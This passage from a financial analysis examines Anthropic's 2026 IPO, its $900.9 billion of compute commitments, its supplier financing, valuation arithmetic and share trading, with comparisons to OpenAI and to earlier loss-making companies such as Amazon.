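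Cloud companies have high fixed costs and cut prices often, but they earn good profits because moving years of data and software to a competitor is slow and risky. Companies that buy AI models through a simple connection do not yet face that obstacle, as Replit showed by switching in a matter of hours.

AI developers, like airlines, pay for capacity before they know whether they can sell it. Airline passengers mostly choose by price and schedule, and a better seat rarely wins an airline many customers for long. But AI developers can still win customers back with a better product, as Anthropic hoped to do with Opus 5.5.

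The market for models currently looks most like the market for memory chips. A memory maker pays for each new generation before it sells any, buyers can switch between makers fairly easily, and the price of a given amount of memory falls steeply over time. Makers earn very high profits during a shortage and lose them when too much capacity arrives. Anthropic has followed the first part of this pattern in 2026, with its revenue per dollar of compute peaking during the spring shortage and falling in the summer as competitors cut prices.

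AI developers may earn less over a full cycle than memory makers. Only three large companies now make most of the world's memory because the cost of each generation drove the others out, whereas Chinese developers are still entering the AI model market and giving their models away. Stronger integration with customers' systems could offset this and make the business more like cloud computing. The best evidence would be large customers staying with a developer through a whole generation in which a competitor's models are both better and cheaper.

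## Can the companies pay for the computing they have already ordered?

Falling prices do more harm to AI developers because they can't cut their costs as quickly as customers can cut their spending, since they order most of their compute long before they use it. Anthropic's prospectus of November 10 lists $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, with payments running to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That is about 13 years of sales at the third-quarter rate.

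### Ordering too much or too little

A data center needs a site, a power supply, a building and chips before it can run a model. Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that building or reserving one takes a year or two, so a developer has to guess its sales that far ahead.

He gave an example based on Anthropic's growth. Revenue was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026 after growing roughly tenfold each year. If that continued, it would reach $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, and Anthropic could order $1 trillion a year of compute to match. But he said nothing could save the company from bankruptcy if revenue reached only $800 billion, if the growth came a year late, or if it was fivefold instead of tenfold.

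AI companies that order too little computing can lose customers. In a November survey by the research firm Futurum, 62 percent of companies using Claude said that usage or capacity limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. The figure was 37 percent for ChatGPT and 32 percent for Gemini, Patience reported. Anthropic can cover some of the shortage with short-term compute, but only at the high prices that helped cause its third-quarter loss.

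Amodei argued on the podcast that a developer's profit in any year depends mostly on how well it predicted demand. Suppose a company pays $100 billion a year for compute and plans to use half of it to serve customers, which supports $150 billion of revenue and leaves $50 billion before other costs. If customers want only half as much, revenue falls to $75 billion and the company loses $25 billion, though it has more compute free for research. If they want 50% more, revenue rises to $225 billion and the company makes $125 billion, but it has only $25 billion of compute left to develop its next model.

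Amodei has said that Anthropic plans for slow growth, near the 10th percentile of the outcomes it considers possible. If its estimates are good, revenue should beat the plan about nine times in ten. He said in February that things would have to go "pretty badly" for the company to be in financial trouble. Anthropic has ordered far more compute since then, so that claim needs checking against its current contracts.

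### What the contracts require

Many of these contracts are "take-or-pay," meaning the buyer owes a minimum payment even if it doesn't use the capacity. Suppose Larch reserves chips for three years at $1.2 million a year and its sales then halve. Larch still owes $1.2 million a year, so its computing cost per translation doubles.

On these terms, Anthropic owes Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion. It pays only as they deliver the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). A late data center therefore delays both Anthropic's payments and its sales. Tully estimated that Anthropic could not cancel about 70 percent of the value of the main contracts in its first filing.

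Anthropic's chip leases with Broadcom run for five years, but some of its power and data center arrangements run for 20 years, with prices that rise every year. Some of the planned sites will generate their own electricity from natural gas, and Anthropic will pay for the fuel with no cap on its price. These terms come from *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

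Anthropic is trying to keep some freedom by reserving buildings early and ordering the chips later. This could save a lot, since Tully put chips and other equipment at around 80 percent of a data center's cost. Anthropic calls this approach Anthropic Direct and opened its first such site this year.

### When the $900.9 billion falls due

| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
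| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

Anthropic spends about $40 billion a year on compute. Its bill will nearly double in the next year and roughly triple after that.

The version of the prospectus filed on November 2 gave a slightly lower total of $895.4 billion, including $69.8 billion in the first year and $447.5 billion before 2031. About $213.8 billion of the total, nearly a quarter, was subject to termination rights or to conditions such as a supplier securing financing, a site or regulatory approval. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that only $4.3 billion of that conditional sum falls in the first year. Anthropic therefore has little room to reduce its bill before October 2027 and much more room later.

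Two smaller cloud companies, Lambda and Nscale, account for over a third of the conditional sum. Patience reported that Anthropic may end a $34.9 billion contract with Lambda because Lambda missed a deadline for leasing a site. Another contract, worth up to $44.6 billion, depends on Nscale finding financing that it does not yet have.

Anthropic could also end its SpaceX contracts, which either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once initial periods expire in January and March 2027. They cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Only $4.3 billion of conditional payments are due in the first year, so the $213.8 billion of conditional contracts probably excludes most of the SpaceX spending. Kahn put the first filing's commitments to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX at $389.9 billion, which leaves roughly $120 billion for SpaceX. Together, the SpaceX and conditional contracts make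 up more than a third of Anthropic's total commitments, and it may never have to pay that share.

Reports in October gave much lower totals, because Anthropic's first filing left the total blank and reporters added up different parts of it:

- Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gave the lowest of the main totals.
- Tully's $630 billion covered seven contracts for cloud services and chip leases.
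- Kahn counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and up to $750 billion with chip leases.
- Parekh added up the contracts partner by partner and reached about $800 billion.

The filing's subtotals overlapped, so none of these writers could simply add them. The filing also gave some figures as of June 30 and described newer deals separately. The November total covers contracts signed both before and after September 30.

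Anthropic's commitments have grown about as fast as its sales. At the end of 2025, it had $54.6 billion of minimum purchase commitments and $50.2 billion of leases that had not begun, or at most $105 billion in all. The total is now almost nine times as large. Run-rate revenue also rose ninefold over about the same period, from $9 billion to about $81 billion at the end of October. But Anthropic made these commitments during the fastest growth in its history, and they would not shrink if sales fell.

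### How much revenue Anthropic needs

Anthropic had $131.7 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to Parekh, though Tully's count was $122 billion. The IPO brought in $91.6 billion, and seven suppliers bought another $26.0 billion of shares at the same time (Anthropic, 2026). Using Parekh's figure, the total is about $250 billion before fees. If Anthropic had no revenue and no other costs, this money would cover its compute commitments until about spring 2029.

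The commitments become harder to meet from October 2027, after which they average $117 billion a year. In the third quarter, Anthropic had revenue of $1.72 for each dollar of compute. To keep that ratio, it would need revenue of about $200 billion a year, roughly three times its annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion.

Anthropic could average that much between October 2027 and the end of 2030 if its sales grew by about 50 percent each year from now on. They grew by almost 50 percent in the third quarter alone.

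The table shows what would happen at lower levels of revenue. It assumes that Anthropic's other costs stay at a third of revenue, as they were in the third quarter, excluding the donation charge.

| Average revenue per year, October 2027 to 2030 | Compute | Other costs | Result per year | Result over the whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $117 billion | $67 billion | +$16 billion | +$52 billion |
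| $135 billion (growth a year late) | $117 billion | $45 billion | −$27 billion | −$88 billion |
| $100 billion (half the target) | $117 billion | $33 billion | −$50 billion | −$163 billion |
| $68 billion (no growth) | $117 billion | $23 billion | −$72 billion | −$234 billion |

Anthropic would break even at about $175 billion in annual revenue. At $100 billion, compute alone would cost more than its revenue, and the losses would use up about two-thirds of its cash. If revenue did not grow, it would lose about $26 billion in the year to September 2027 and run out of money around the end of 2030.

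On these numbers, a one-year delay would cost Anthropic around $90 billion, a very large loss but one it has the cash to survive. Amodei's warning about being wrong by a year therefore does not apply to what Anthropic has ordered, which is cautious compared with his trillion-dollar example. Shareholders may not be reassured, since they would bear the loss.

The calculation leaves out several things that could change the answer:

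- The commitments are minimums. A company with $200 billion of sales would probably need more compute than Anthropic has ordered so far, so the top row is too optimistic. The lower rows are more reliable, because a company with weak sales would stop ordering.
- Some of the conditional contracts will fall away. If all those due after September 2027 fell before 2031 and then collapsed, the bill would drop from $117 billion a year to about $53 billion. Anthropic would also have fewer chips with which to earn revenue.
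- Prices may keep falling, which would reduce revenue from the same chips. Better software and cheaper long-term capacity would push the other way.
- Payments will not be even. They probably rise toward 2030, and Anthropic can delay some of them by borrowing from Broadcom.

The Financial Times calculated a much higher target for Anthropic, $602 billion of revenue a year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Set $602 Billion Revenue Test* (2026). The newspaper treated the commitments as roughly $1 trillion of invested capital and required a 20 percent return after tax, or $200 billion a year. At a 17 percent tax rate, that return requires about $241 billion of operating profit, which at a 40 percent operating margin means $602 billion of revenue.

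Anthropic would need less revenue than this to pay its bills. It will pay most of the $900.9 billion out of its sales over almost two decades, so it never has $1 trillion invested at once. The calculation also counts some costs twice, because an operating margin is what remains after paying for compute. The $602 billion is better read as the revenue that would make these contracts an excellent investment.

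### OpenAI's orders

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so outsiders cannot separate its firm orders from its plans. Altman said in November 2025 that the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. By February 2026 it was telling investors to expect around $600 billion of compute spending through 2030. The two figures cover different periods, and some of the original deals may never have been binding, so the drop does not show how much OpenAI cancelled.

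If the $600 billion covers 2026 to 2030, it averages $120 billion a year, about the same as Anthropic's commitments from late 2027. OpenAI has less money to pay with. Its run-rate revenue was about $50 billion in November, while Anthropic's was $81 billion in October. OpenAI had a little over $100 billion of cash in September and was spending it fast. Investors' reluctance to fully fund OpenAI's latest round therefore matters more than a similar setback would for Anthropic.

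### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Zinner (2026) pointed out in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that some of the companies Anthropic pays for compute are also its shareholders and lenders.

| Supplier | Money for Anthropic | Anthropic's orders |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Up to $40 billion | At least $121.3 billion |
| Amazon | $5 billion in April 2026, and up to $20 billion more | At least $110.0 billion |
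| Microsoft | Up to $5 billion | At least $44.9 billion |
| Nvidia | Up to $10 billion | Mostly through cloud companies |
| Broadcom | Up to $42 billion in loans | About $161 billion of chip leases |

Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reported Amazon's investment, and AllMind reported those by Microsoft and Nvidia. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom also bought shares in the $26.0 billion sale alongside the IPO, as did the chipmakers AMD, Micron and TSMC. They paid the public price of $83 a share. Their $26.0 billion equals about four months of Anthropic's compute commitments for the coming year.

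Anthropic can borrow from Broadcom by paying part of the rent on its Broadcom chips with notes, which are promises to pay later. Broadcom hands over no cash. Rijo found the terms in the exhibits to the prospectus. The notes normally carry interest of 9 percent a year, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter. If Anthropic paid $10 billion of rent this way and left the debt unpaid for five years, it would owe about $15.6 billion.

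Critics object that such deals can make demand look larger than it is. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 million in Larch, and Larch spends all of it on that chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 million of sales and Larch reports a successful fundraising, although no outside customer has paid for anything. In effect, the chipmaker has swapped chips for shares. If Larch fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a customer, as telecom equipment makers did in the early 2000s when customers they had lent to collapsed.

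Anthropic is in a better position than Larch because its revenue already covers its compute costs. Outside investors also bought more than three times as many shares in the IPO as the suppliers did. Suppliers know the industry well, and lending to a fast-growing customer can be a sensible way to win its orders.

Under these terms, Anthropic can count on the money least when it needs it most. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic has not disclosed. If sales disappointed, Anthropic could lose that funding in the same year that it struggled to pay for compute. Amazon's funding depends partly on how much capacity arrives, so construction delays could hold that back too.

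Suppliers also depend on Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors reported that one unnamed customer supplied $5.03 billion, or 34.5 percent, of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, and that Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic. This is consistent with the $5.0 billion Anthropic spent on short-term compute that quarter, but neither company has confirmed the link. If Anthropic ended those contracts, SpaceX could lose about two-thirds of its AI revenue.

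### How long chips keep their value

A chip's cost per quarter depends on how long it stays useful. Spread over five years, SpaceX's third-quarter spending on AI equipment and buildings adds about $800 million to its costs each quarter. If newer chips made the equipment worthless after three years, the true cost would be nearly $1.4 billion a quarter, and a company that had spread the cost over five years would have to report the difference as a loss.

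Anthropic rents most of its chips, but a five-year lease still leaves it with much of the risk that they become outdated. If much better chips appear in the third year, it has to keep paying for the old ones while competitors rent the new ones. So far the market favors owners of existing chips. Anthropic pays a premium for short-term compute, which suggests that buyers don't expect today's chips to be nearly worthless soon.

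Lenders have still asked for protection. In the summer, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged about $36 billion of debt for a company created to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom agreed to support the value of the chips for lenders holding the safest part of the debt, according to *Anthropic's S-1*, by Augment. Cape Fear Advisors put Broadcom's guarantee at $29 billion. If Anthropic stopped paying, the lenders would have the chips as security and Broadcom would bear much of the remaining loss.

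A developer with too much capacity could rent it to someone else. SpaceX now earns billions from renting data centers to Anthropic, which competes with SpaceX's own Grok. But SpaceX found a tenant during a shortage of computing. If Anthropic had spare chips, the reason would most likely be that demand for AI had fallen or that several developers had built too much, and other companies would then be trying to rent out their chips too.

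The power contracts would be harder to escape than the chip leases. Global Data Center Hub noted that lenders can at least take back the chips behind a lease, but a gas plant built for one data center offers no similar fallback. A 20-year power contract also lasts as long as four consecutive five-year chip leases.

### Lenders and local politics

Much of the capacity that Anthropic has ordered does not exist yet, and its suppliers have to borrow to build it. Lenders have become wary of smaller cloud companies. Patience reported that unsecured bonds of CoreWeave, one of the largest specialists in renting out AI chips, yield around 15 percent. Nvidia said in November that it would be "disciplined and selective" in supporting such companies, and that its commitments would apply only once the companies had their own financing and working capacity.

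Developers eventually pay for cloud companies' higher interest through their rent. If a cloud company borrows $1 billion for chips and repays it in equal annual installments over five years, it pays $257 million a year at 9 percent interest and $298 million at 15 percent. To cover the difference, it would have to raise the part of its rent that repays the loan by about 16 percent.

Elon Musk wrote in October that debt markets had almost closed to companies without substantial revenue beyond AI data centers. His company SpaceX rents out compute and would gain if smaller competitors failed, but Lambda's missed deadline and Nscale's missing financing support his claim. Tight credit would leave Anthropic owing less but depending more on Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which can pay for construction from their other businesses.

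Data centers also need political approval. They use enormous amounts of electricity, and politicians have to answer to households worried about their power bills. Regulatory approval is one of the conditions attached to Anthropic's $213.8 billion of uncertain contracts. Anthropic has publicly promised to cover any increase in consumers' electricity prices that its data centers cause, including the cost of new grid equipment. It has not put a limit on that promise, so it may have to pay more than the $900.9 billion.

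When AI shares fell sharply after the midterm elections in November, Reuters reported that investors were worried about slower data center construction under the Democrats, among other things. A slowdown would hurt a developer that needs more capacity to grow, but it would help one that had ordered too much, because its competitors could not add capacity either and prices would fall more slowly. Anthropic was still short of compute in November, so for now a slowdown would probably hurt it more than help it.

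## What do the share prices assume, and what would make them pay off?

Anthropic's shareholders own whatever is left after the company has paid for its compute, staff and other expenses. The $83 offer price valued the shares at about 40 times the company's sales over the past year, so nearly all of their value depends on profits that Anthropic has yet to earn. An analyst can judge such a price by forecasting the profits and working out what they are worth today, or by starting from the price and asking what profits would justify it.

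### Discounted cash flow and the reverse method

Discounted cash flow values a company by the cash it will produce for its owners, and counts later cash for less. An investor who wants a return of 10 percent a year will pay $100 today for $110 in one year or $121 in two years.

Suppose an investor expects Larch, the invented patent translator, to burn $5 million in its first year, break even in the second, and produce $5 million in the third and $10 million in the fourth. After that, its cash grows by 3 percent a year forever. To value the cash from the fifth year on, the investor divides that year's $10.3 million by 7 percent, which is the 10 percent required return minus the 3 percent growth rate. The result is $147 million in year four, or about $100 million today. The first four years add $6 million, so Larch is worth about $107 million.

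An investor who wanted 12 percent a year would pay only $78 million for Larch, even though the business is the same. Young companies' valuations are this sensitive to the required return because they would earn most of their cash far in the future.

The reverse method starts from the market price. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, recommended it in June in a podcast interview published as *Full Transcript*. He said a spreadsheet can solve for any input, so an investor can calculate how large a company's market or margin would have to be to justify its price, and then decide whether that is believable.

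### What $1.5 trillion requires of Anthropic

The calculation for Anthropic at its offer price has four steps. It uses the fully diluted valuation of $1.5 trillion, because holders of options and convertible notes will also share in the profits.

1. An investor wants 10 percent a year for ten years. If Anthropic pays no dividends, its value has to grow from $1.5 trillion to $3.9 trillion.
2. If investors then pay 25 times annual earnings for the shares, Anthropic needs a yearly profit of about $156 billion.
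3. If it keeps 25 cents of each dollar of sales as profit, it needs revenue of about $620 billion.
4. Its revenue in the past twelve months was about $35 billion, so sales have to grow by 33 percent a year for a decade.

Anthropic would need annual revenue of about four-fifths of Walmart's, at a far higher profit margin. Walmart had revenue of $188.8 billion in its latest quarter, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as Anthropic debut fails to lift AI trade* (2026).

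| Assumption that changes | Profit needed in year ten | Revenue needed | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $156 billion | $620 billion | 33% |
| Investors want 12% a year | $186 billion | $745 billion | 36% |
| Net margin of 35% | $156 billion | $445 billion | 29% |
| Net margin of 15% | $156 billion | $1,040 billion | 40% |
| Shares trade at 20 times earnings | $195 billion | $780 billion | 36% |
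| Number of shares grows 2% a year | $190 billion | $760 billion | 36% |
| 15% margin, 20 times earnings and 2% more shares a year | $237 billion | $1,580 billion | 46% |
| Buyer pays $120 a share instead of $83 | $225 billion | $900 billion | 38% |

The margin matters most. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was 15 percent before tax and share-based pay, so a net margin of 25 percent would be a large improvement. New shares matter less unless Anthropic has to raise a lot more money. Share-based pay at its recent level would add only about 0.3 percent a year to the share count. Share-count growth of 2 percent a year would mean another fundraising as large as November's roughly every four years.

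A required return of 10 percent is also modest at present. Ten-year US government bonds yielded 5.02 percent on December 4, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026), so investors would earn only about five percentage points more for taking far more risk.

### Whether such growth has happened before

Few large companies have grown by 33 percent a year for long. From 1950 to 2024, US public companies with sales of $8 billion to $12 billion grew by an average of 5.7 percent a year over the next five years, with a standard deviation of 9.6 points (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2026, *Bayes and Base Rates*). Growth of 33 percent would be nearly three standard deviations above that average, and Anthropic would have to sustain it for ten years from a larger sales base.

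The fastest companies have come close. Tesla and Meta each took seven years to grow from $10 billion to $100 billion in annual revenue, and Nvidia, Apple and Amazon took eight, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth*. Growing tenfold in seven years means growing 39 percent a year.

These records are a weaker guide to Anthropic's next few years than to its next ten. In ten months, Anthropic's run-rate revenue grew from $9 billion to about $81 billion, most of the growth that took Tesla seven years. OpenAI and Anthropic were growing about as fast as any company of their size ever had, or faster, according to an August analysis for Epoch AI by You and Bye. Morgan Stanley, where Mauboussin works, also accepted in a follow-up that nothing in past results makes such forecasts unachievable.

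The 33 percent also overstates the growth Anthropic still needs, because its sales have risen so fast. It needs 25 percent a year from the third quarter's annualized revenue of $68 billion, or 23 percent from October's run rate. Both are very high rates to keep up for a decade, but the next two years could make the task much easier or nearly impossible.

The same arithmetic shows what a buyer would earn if Anthropic fell short. The table assumes a 25 percent margin, a price of 25 times earnings and no new shares.

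| Revenue in year ten | Value of a share | Yearly return for a buyer at $83 | Yearly return for a buyer at $120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $69 | −1.8% | −5.4% |
| $400 billion | $138 | 5.2% | 1.4% |
| $620 billion | $214 | 10.0% | 6.0% |
| $1,000 billion | $346 | 15.3% | 11.2% |

Even if Anthropic's revenue grew more than elevenfold, to $400 billion, an investor who bought at $120 would have earned more from US government bonds.

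### What analysts have said it is worth

Before the IPO, Anthropic's valuation was based on a forecast that its revenue would reach $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028, Reuters reported in August. Investors looked that far ahead because the company was growing so quickly. Some of its backers expected a valuation of $2 trillion or more at the time, over twice the $965 billion of its last private round, according to Gerut. ION Analytics calculated that $2 trillion was about 30 times Anthropic's run-rate revenue in July but 10 times the 2028 forecast.

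An expensive share can look cheap when its price is compared with future sales. In the calculation above, a mature Anthropic is worth 6.25 times its sales. At that multiple, sales of $200 billion in 2028 would value it at $1.25 trillion, less than its IPO valuation. An investor who bought at the offer price would make money by 2028 only if other investors were willing to pay a higher multiple because they still expected years of fast growth.

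In June, the research firm PitchBook applied a stricter test. It calculated that, with a required return of 12 percent, Anthropic would need $120 billion to $135 billion of free cash flow by 2030 to be worth $965 billion. Free cash flow is the cash left after operating costs, taxes and equipment. If Anthropic kept 30 to 35 percent of its revenue as free cash flow, it would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion. At the offer price of $1.5 trillion, the same method would require revenue of roughly $540 billion to $700 billion by 2030.

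These figures are so high partly because PitchBook assumed that growth would drop to 3 percent a year after 2030. A company that had just multiplied its sales sevenfold in four years would probably keep growing faster than that for a while, so less revenue in 2030 could justify the same price. PitchBook's scenarios used the same approach:

| Scenario | Gross margin | Revenue in 2030 | Value of Anthropic |
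|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | Below 35% | $150–200 billion | $180–290 billion |
| Middle | 40–50% | $250–350 billion | $550–875 billion |
| Optimistic | 55% or more | $400–500 billion | $1,150–1,650 billion |

The offer price falls inside the optimistic range, and $120 a share, or about $2.2 trillion, is well above it. Anthropic's sales have grown since PitchBook's analysis in June, when the run rate was $47 billion. The IPO valued the company at about 18 times run-rate revenue, down from 20.5 times in the last private round. At $120 a share, the multiple is about 27.

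Stockbrokers were more optimistic once trading began. Melius Research set a price target of $155 and Needham $150 (Kitson, 2026, *Anthropic sees valuation fall back below $2tn after strong stock market debut*). By November 24, Oppenheimer had followed with $150, Canaccord with $135 and Wedbush with $120 (Moadel, 2026, *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target*).

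Needham expects Anthropic's revenue to grow by more than 150 percent in 2027. If sales stay at October's pace for the rest of 2026, that growth would bring 2027 revenue to at least $130 billion, and Needham's target price would value the company at about 20 times that revenue. If Needham is right about 2027, Anthropic would then need to grow about 19 percent a year to reach $620 billion, the revenue that would give a buyer at $83 a 10 percent return.

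These five brokers probably did not help sell the shares, because all five published research within a week, and US industry rules bar banks that sold an IPO from publishing research on the company for at least ten days. Morgan Stanley did help sell them, and in June PitchBook named Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan as the other banks in early talks for the job. Price targets from these banks' analysts will deserve more suspicion when they appear, because banks want to keep companies as clients. Brokers outside the sale have a milder conflict of interest, since they may hope to work on Anthropic's next share sale.

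Fund managers who were not involved in selling the shares sounded more cautious. Kaush Amin of US Bank Asset Management told Reuters that Anthropic's valuation "assumes years of rapid growth" and recommended waiting for the company's first public results.

### Wages or software budgets

Canaccord's target assumes that AI companies can earn money from what businesses spend on labor and operations, as well as from their software budgets. Suppose a company spends $1,000 a year on software for an office worker who costs it $60,000. If AI can do a third of the job, it saves the company $20,000, so the company could pay many times its old software bill and still save money. SpaceX's prospectus put the AI market at $26 trillion a year. Damodaran was willing to accept $5 trillion or $6 trillion, which is still several times what the world spends on software. Anthropic's $620 billion would be about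 a ninth of Damodaran's figure.

But the wages saved only set an upper limit on the price. If Anthropic had the only model that could do the work, it might charge $15,000 of the $20,000 saved per person, and could reach $620 billion by doing a third of the work of 41 million people. If competitors pushed the price down to $3,000, customers would keep the rest of the savings, and Anthropic would have to do a third of the work of more than 200 million people. This is a serious objection, because OpenAI more than halved the price of its main models between July and September.

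Damodaran's own objection is the cost of running AI. Software companies spend almost nothing to serve one more customer, but every AI answer uses chips and electricity, so he expects AI's gross margins to stay low. In June he thought the best AI was so expensive to run that it was worth using only to replace someone as costly as a million-dollar consultant. Developers would have to make it much cheaper for it to be worth using in ordinary jobs.

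Developers have since made it much cheaper, which weakens that part of his argument. But the cheaper models also bring in less per task, and customers of the web host Vercel increased their spending far less than their use of AI. The optimists are probably right that AI will do a great deal of paid work, but it is much less certain that the developers can keep enough of the savings.

Sales growth can add little to a company's value when margins are low. When Damodaran valued SpaceX, he raised his estimate of its AI sales after reading the prospectus, but the low margins almost cancelled out the gain. He valued the whole company at $1.3 trillion, compared with a market value of $1.77 trillion at its IPO and about $2.7 trillion shortly afterwards. He called it a great company at the wrong price, but said that, given the uncertainty, someone else could reasonably arrive at $2 trillion.

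### How the shares have traded

Anthropic's shares closed their first day at $97.17, 17 percent above the $83 offer price. On November 24 they fell below the offer price for the first time (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*). They fell to $73.85 that week, then recovered to close at $106.45 on November 30 (AiSeek, 2026, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*). By December 3 they were at $121, according to the German report *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026).

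The next day the shares hit a record of $124.17, then fell to $114.44 within the first 17 minutes of trading (TMTPost, *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*). By the afternoon they were back to about $120, or 45 percent above the offer price (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*).

Anthropic's fully diluted value rose from about $1.3 trillion at its low to $2.2 trillion at its record, although the company published no new accounts in between. By the reverse method, the growth needed for a 10 percent return rose from 32 to 39 percent a year. Reasonable people could easily disagree by seven percentage points in a ten-year forecast, so fairly small changes in investors' opinions can move the company's value by hundreds of billions of dollars.

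Some of the news in those weeks was relevant to Anthropic's future. Patrick Moorhead, an industry analyst who owned the shares, said he would sell them because Jensen Huang had returned as Nvidia's chief executive and would push open-weight models harder. That threat is real but was hardly a surprise, since Nvidia had agreed to buy the open-model website Hugging Face months before the IPO.

SpaceX's shares rose quickly after the company listed in June but fell below the $135 offer price about a month later. On November 24 they traded at $130.26, which valued the company at roughly $1.7 trillion. Investors who bought at the June valuation of $2.7 trillion had lost more than a third of their money, and the price was still about 30 percent above Damodaran's estimate.

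After the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu listed in January, MiniMax's shares rose to 109 percent above their offer price, and Zhipu's underwriters were soon reselling shares at 64 to 125 percent above Zhipu's offer price. Buyers valued both companies at well over 100 times their sales, so those gains depended even more on distant profits than Anthropic's do.

### OpenAI's asking price

OpenAI has no daily share price, only the valuations at which private investors agree to buy. In June, PitchBook put OpenAI's valuation at $852 billion, or 26 to 34 times run-rate revenue. By the fall the company was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, and then, according to Yicai, lowered its target to $1.25 trillion. At a run rate of $50 billion, $1.25 trillion is 25 times revenue, slightly below the multiple investors were paying for Anthropic in early December.

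OpenAI's lower valuation is still an asking price, since by the start of December investors had committed only about $11 billion of the $20 billion it wanted. Investors had reason to hesitate, because OpenAI's sales had stopped growing, it expects to burn $45 billion this year, and they could buy shares in Anthropic, which produces cash from its operations, at a similar multiple. OpenAI does not urgently need the money. A person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet.

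### The fall in AI shares

Anthropic listed in the middle of a long decline in AI shares. The shares fell on October 8 after a report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was much lower than investors had believed (Wheatley 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*), and fell sharply again after the midterm elections in November. On Anthropic's first day of trading, the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite lost 2.25 percent. The next day it lost the last of its gains for the year (KSL, *Nasdaq wipes out gains for the year*).

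Investors had several reasons to sell. They doubted that AI spending, which some estimates put at more than $1 trillion this year, would bring returns soon enough. They also worried about political resistance to data centers and the turmoil in Nvidia's leadership. Finally, the Federal Reserve was expected to raise interest rates again in December, and higher rates reduce the value of distant profits most, as the example of Larch shows.

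On December 4 the Nasdaq fell another 2.37 percent after the report that OpenAI's revenue had been flat for two months. Nvidia fell 7.8 percent, the cloud company CoreWeave fell 12 percent, and Oracle, which is building data centers for OpenAI, hit its lowest price in more than three years. Nvidia also had other problems that day, including an expected delay to its quarterly report.

Anthropic's shares barely moved, which suggests investors saw OpenAI's weakness as a problem for the suppliers it has promised to pay, and perhaps as a sign that Anthropic was winning OpenAI's customers. Between Anthropic's first close and December 4, its shares gained about 24 percent while the Nasdaq gained 1 percent. The recovery therefore had more to do with Anthropic, or with who was buying its shares, than with technology shares in general.

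### Why early prices are weak evidence

Anthropic sold only 8.4 percent of its existing shares in the offering, so trading in about $135 billion of stock sets the price of a company valued at $2.2 trillion. Zhipu sold about the same proportion. When so few shares trade, a modest number of enthusiastic buyers can push the price up sharply, because most of the owners who might think it too high cannot yet sell.

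People who own no shares can bet against a company by borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later, but this is difficult and expensive when few are available to borrow. Options, another way to bet on a fall, did not start trading until the week after the IPO. Index funds have to buy when an index adds the company, whatever the price.

Some early buyers were probably also trading on excitement. Individual investors traded about $772 million of Anthropic's shares on the first day, the most for any IPO since Vanda Research began counting in 2012. But most customers who manage their own investments at Vanguard, a large fund company, stayed out, according to *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO* (Almazora, 2026).

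Support from the banks is less of a reason to distrust Anthropic's share price than it would be for most IPOs. Morgan Stanley, which was responsible for steadying the shares, had closed its position by the second day, so the price fell to $73.85 and rose again without that support.

The biggest distortion will last until the insiders can sell. Once the last batch of their shares becomes available, about three times as many shares will be free to trade as on the first day. Dario and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and president, each sold more than $280 million of shares in the IPO. They sold at $83, before anyone knew what the market would pay, so their sales are weak evidence of whether they think $120 is too high.

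## What happened to earlier companies that lost money for years?

Amazon, Uber and Tesla each lost billions of dollars before becoming profitable. WeWork and many of the companies that built fiber-optic networks around 2000 also lost billions, but went bankrupt. Investors were patient with all of them for years. The outcomes depended more on why each company was losing money, and on whether its costs could fall when its sales did.

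### Amazon: customers paid before suppliers did

Amazon sold $15.7 million of books in 1996 and lost $5.8 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Net Bookshop Amazon.com Files to Sell 2.5 Million Shares in IPO*. In May 1997, Amazon announced that it was selling 3 million shares at $18 each, or $54 million in all (Amazon, 1997).

Customers paid Amazon by credit card when they ordered, and Amazon paid its suppliers weeks later. Suppose a bookseller sells $1 million of books a month, owes its suppliers $780,000 for them, and pays a month after its customers do. It holds $780,000 of its suppliers' money. If its sales double, it holds $1.56 million and can spend the increase on warehouses. If its sales then halve, it has to pay its suppliers back $780,000.

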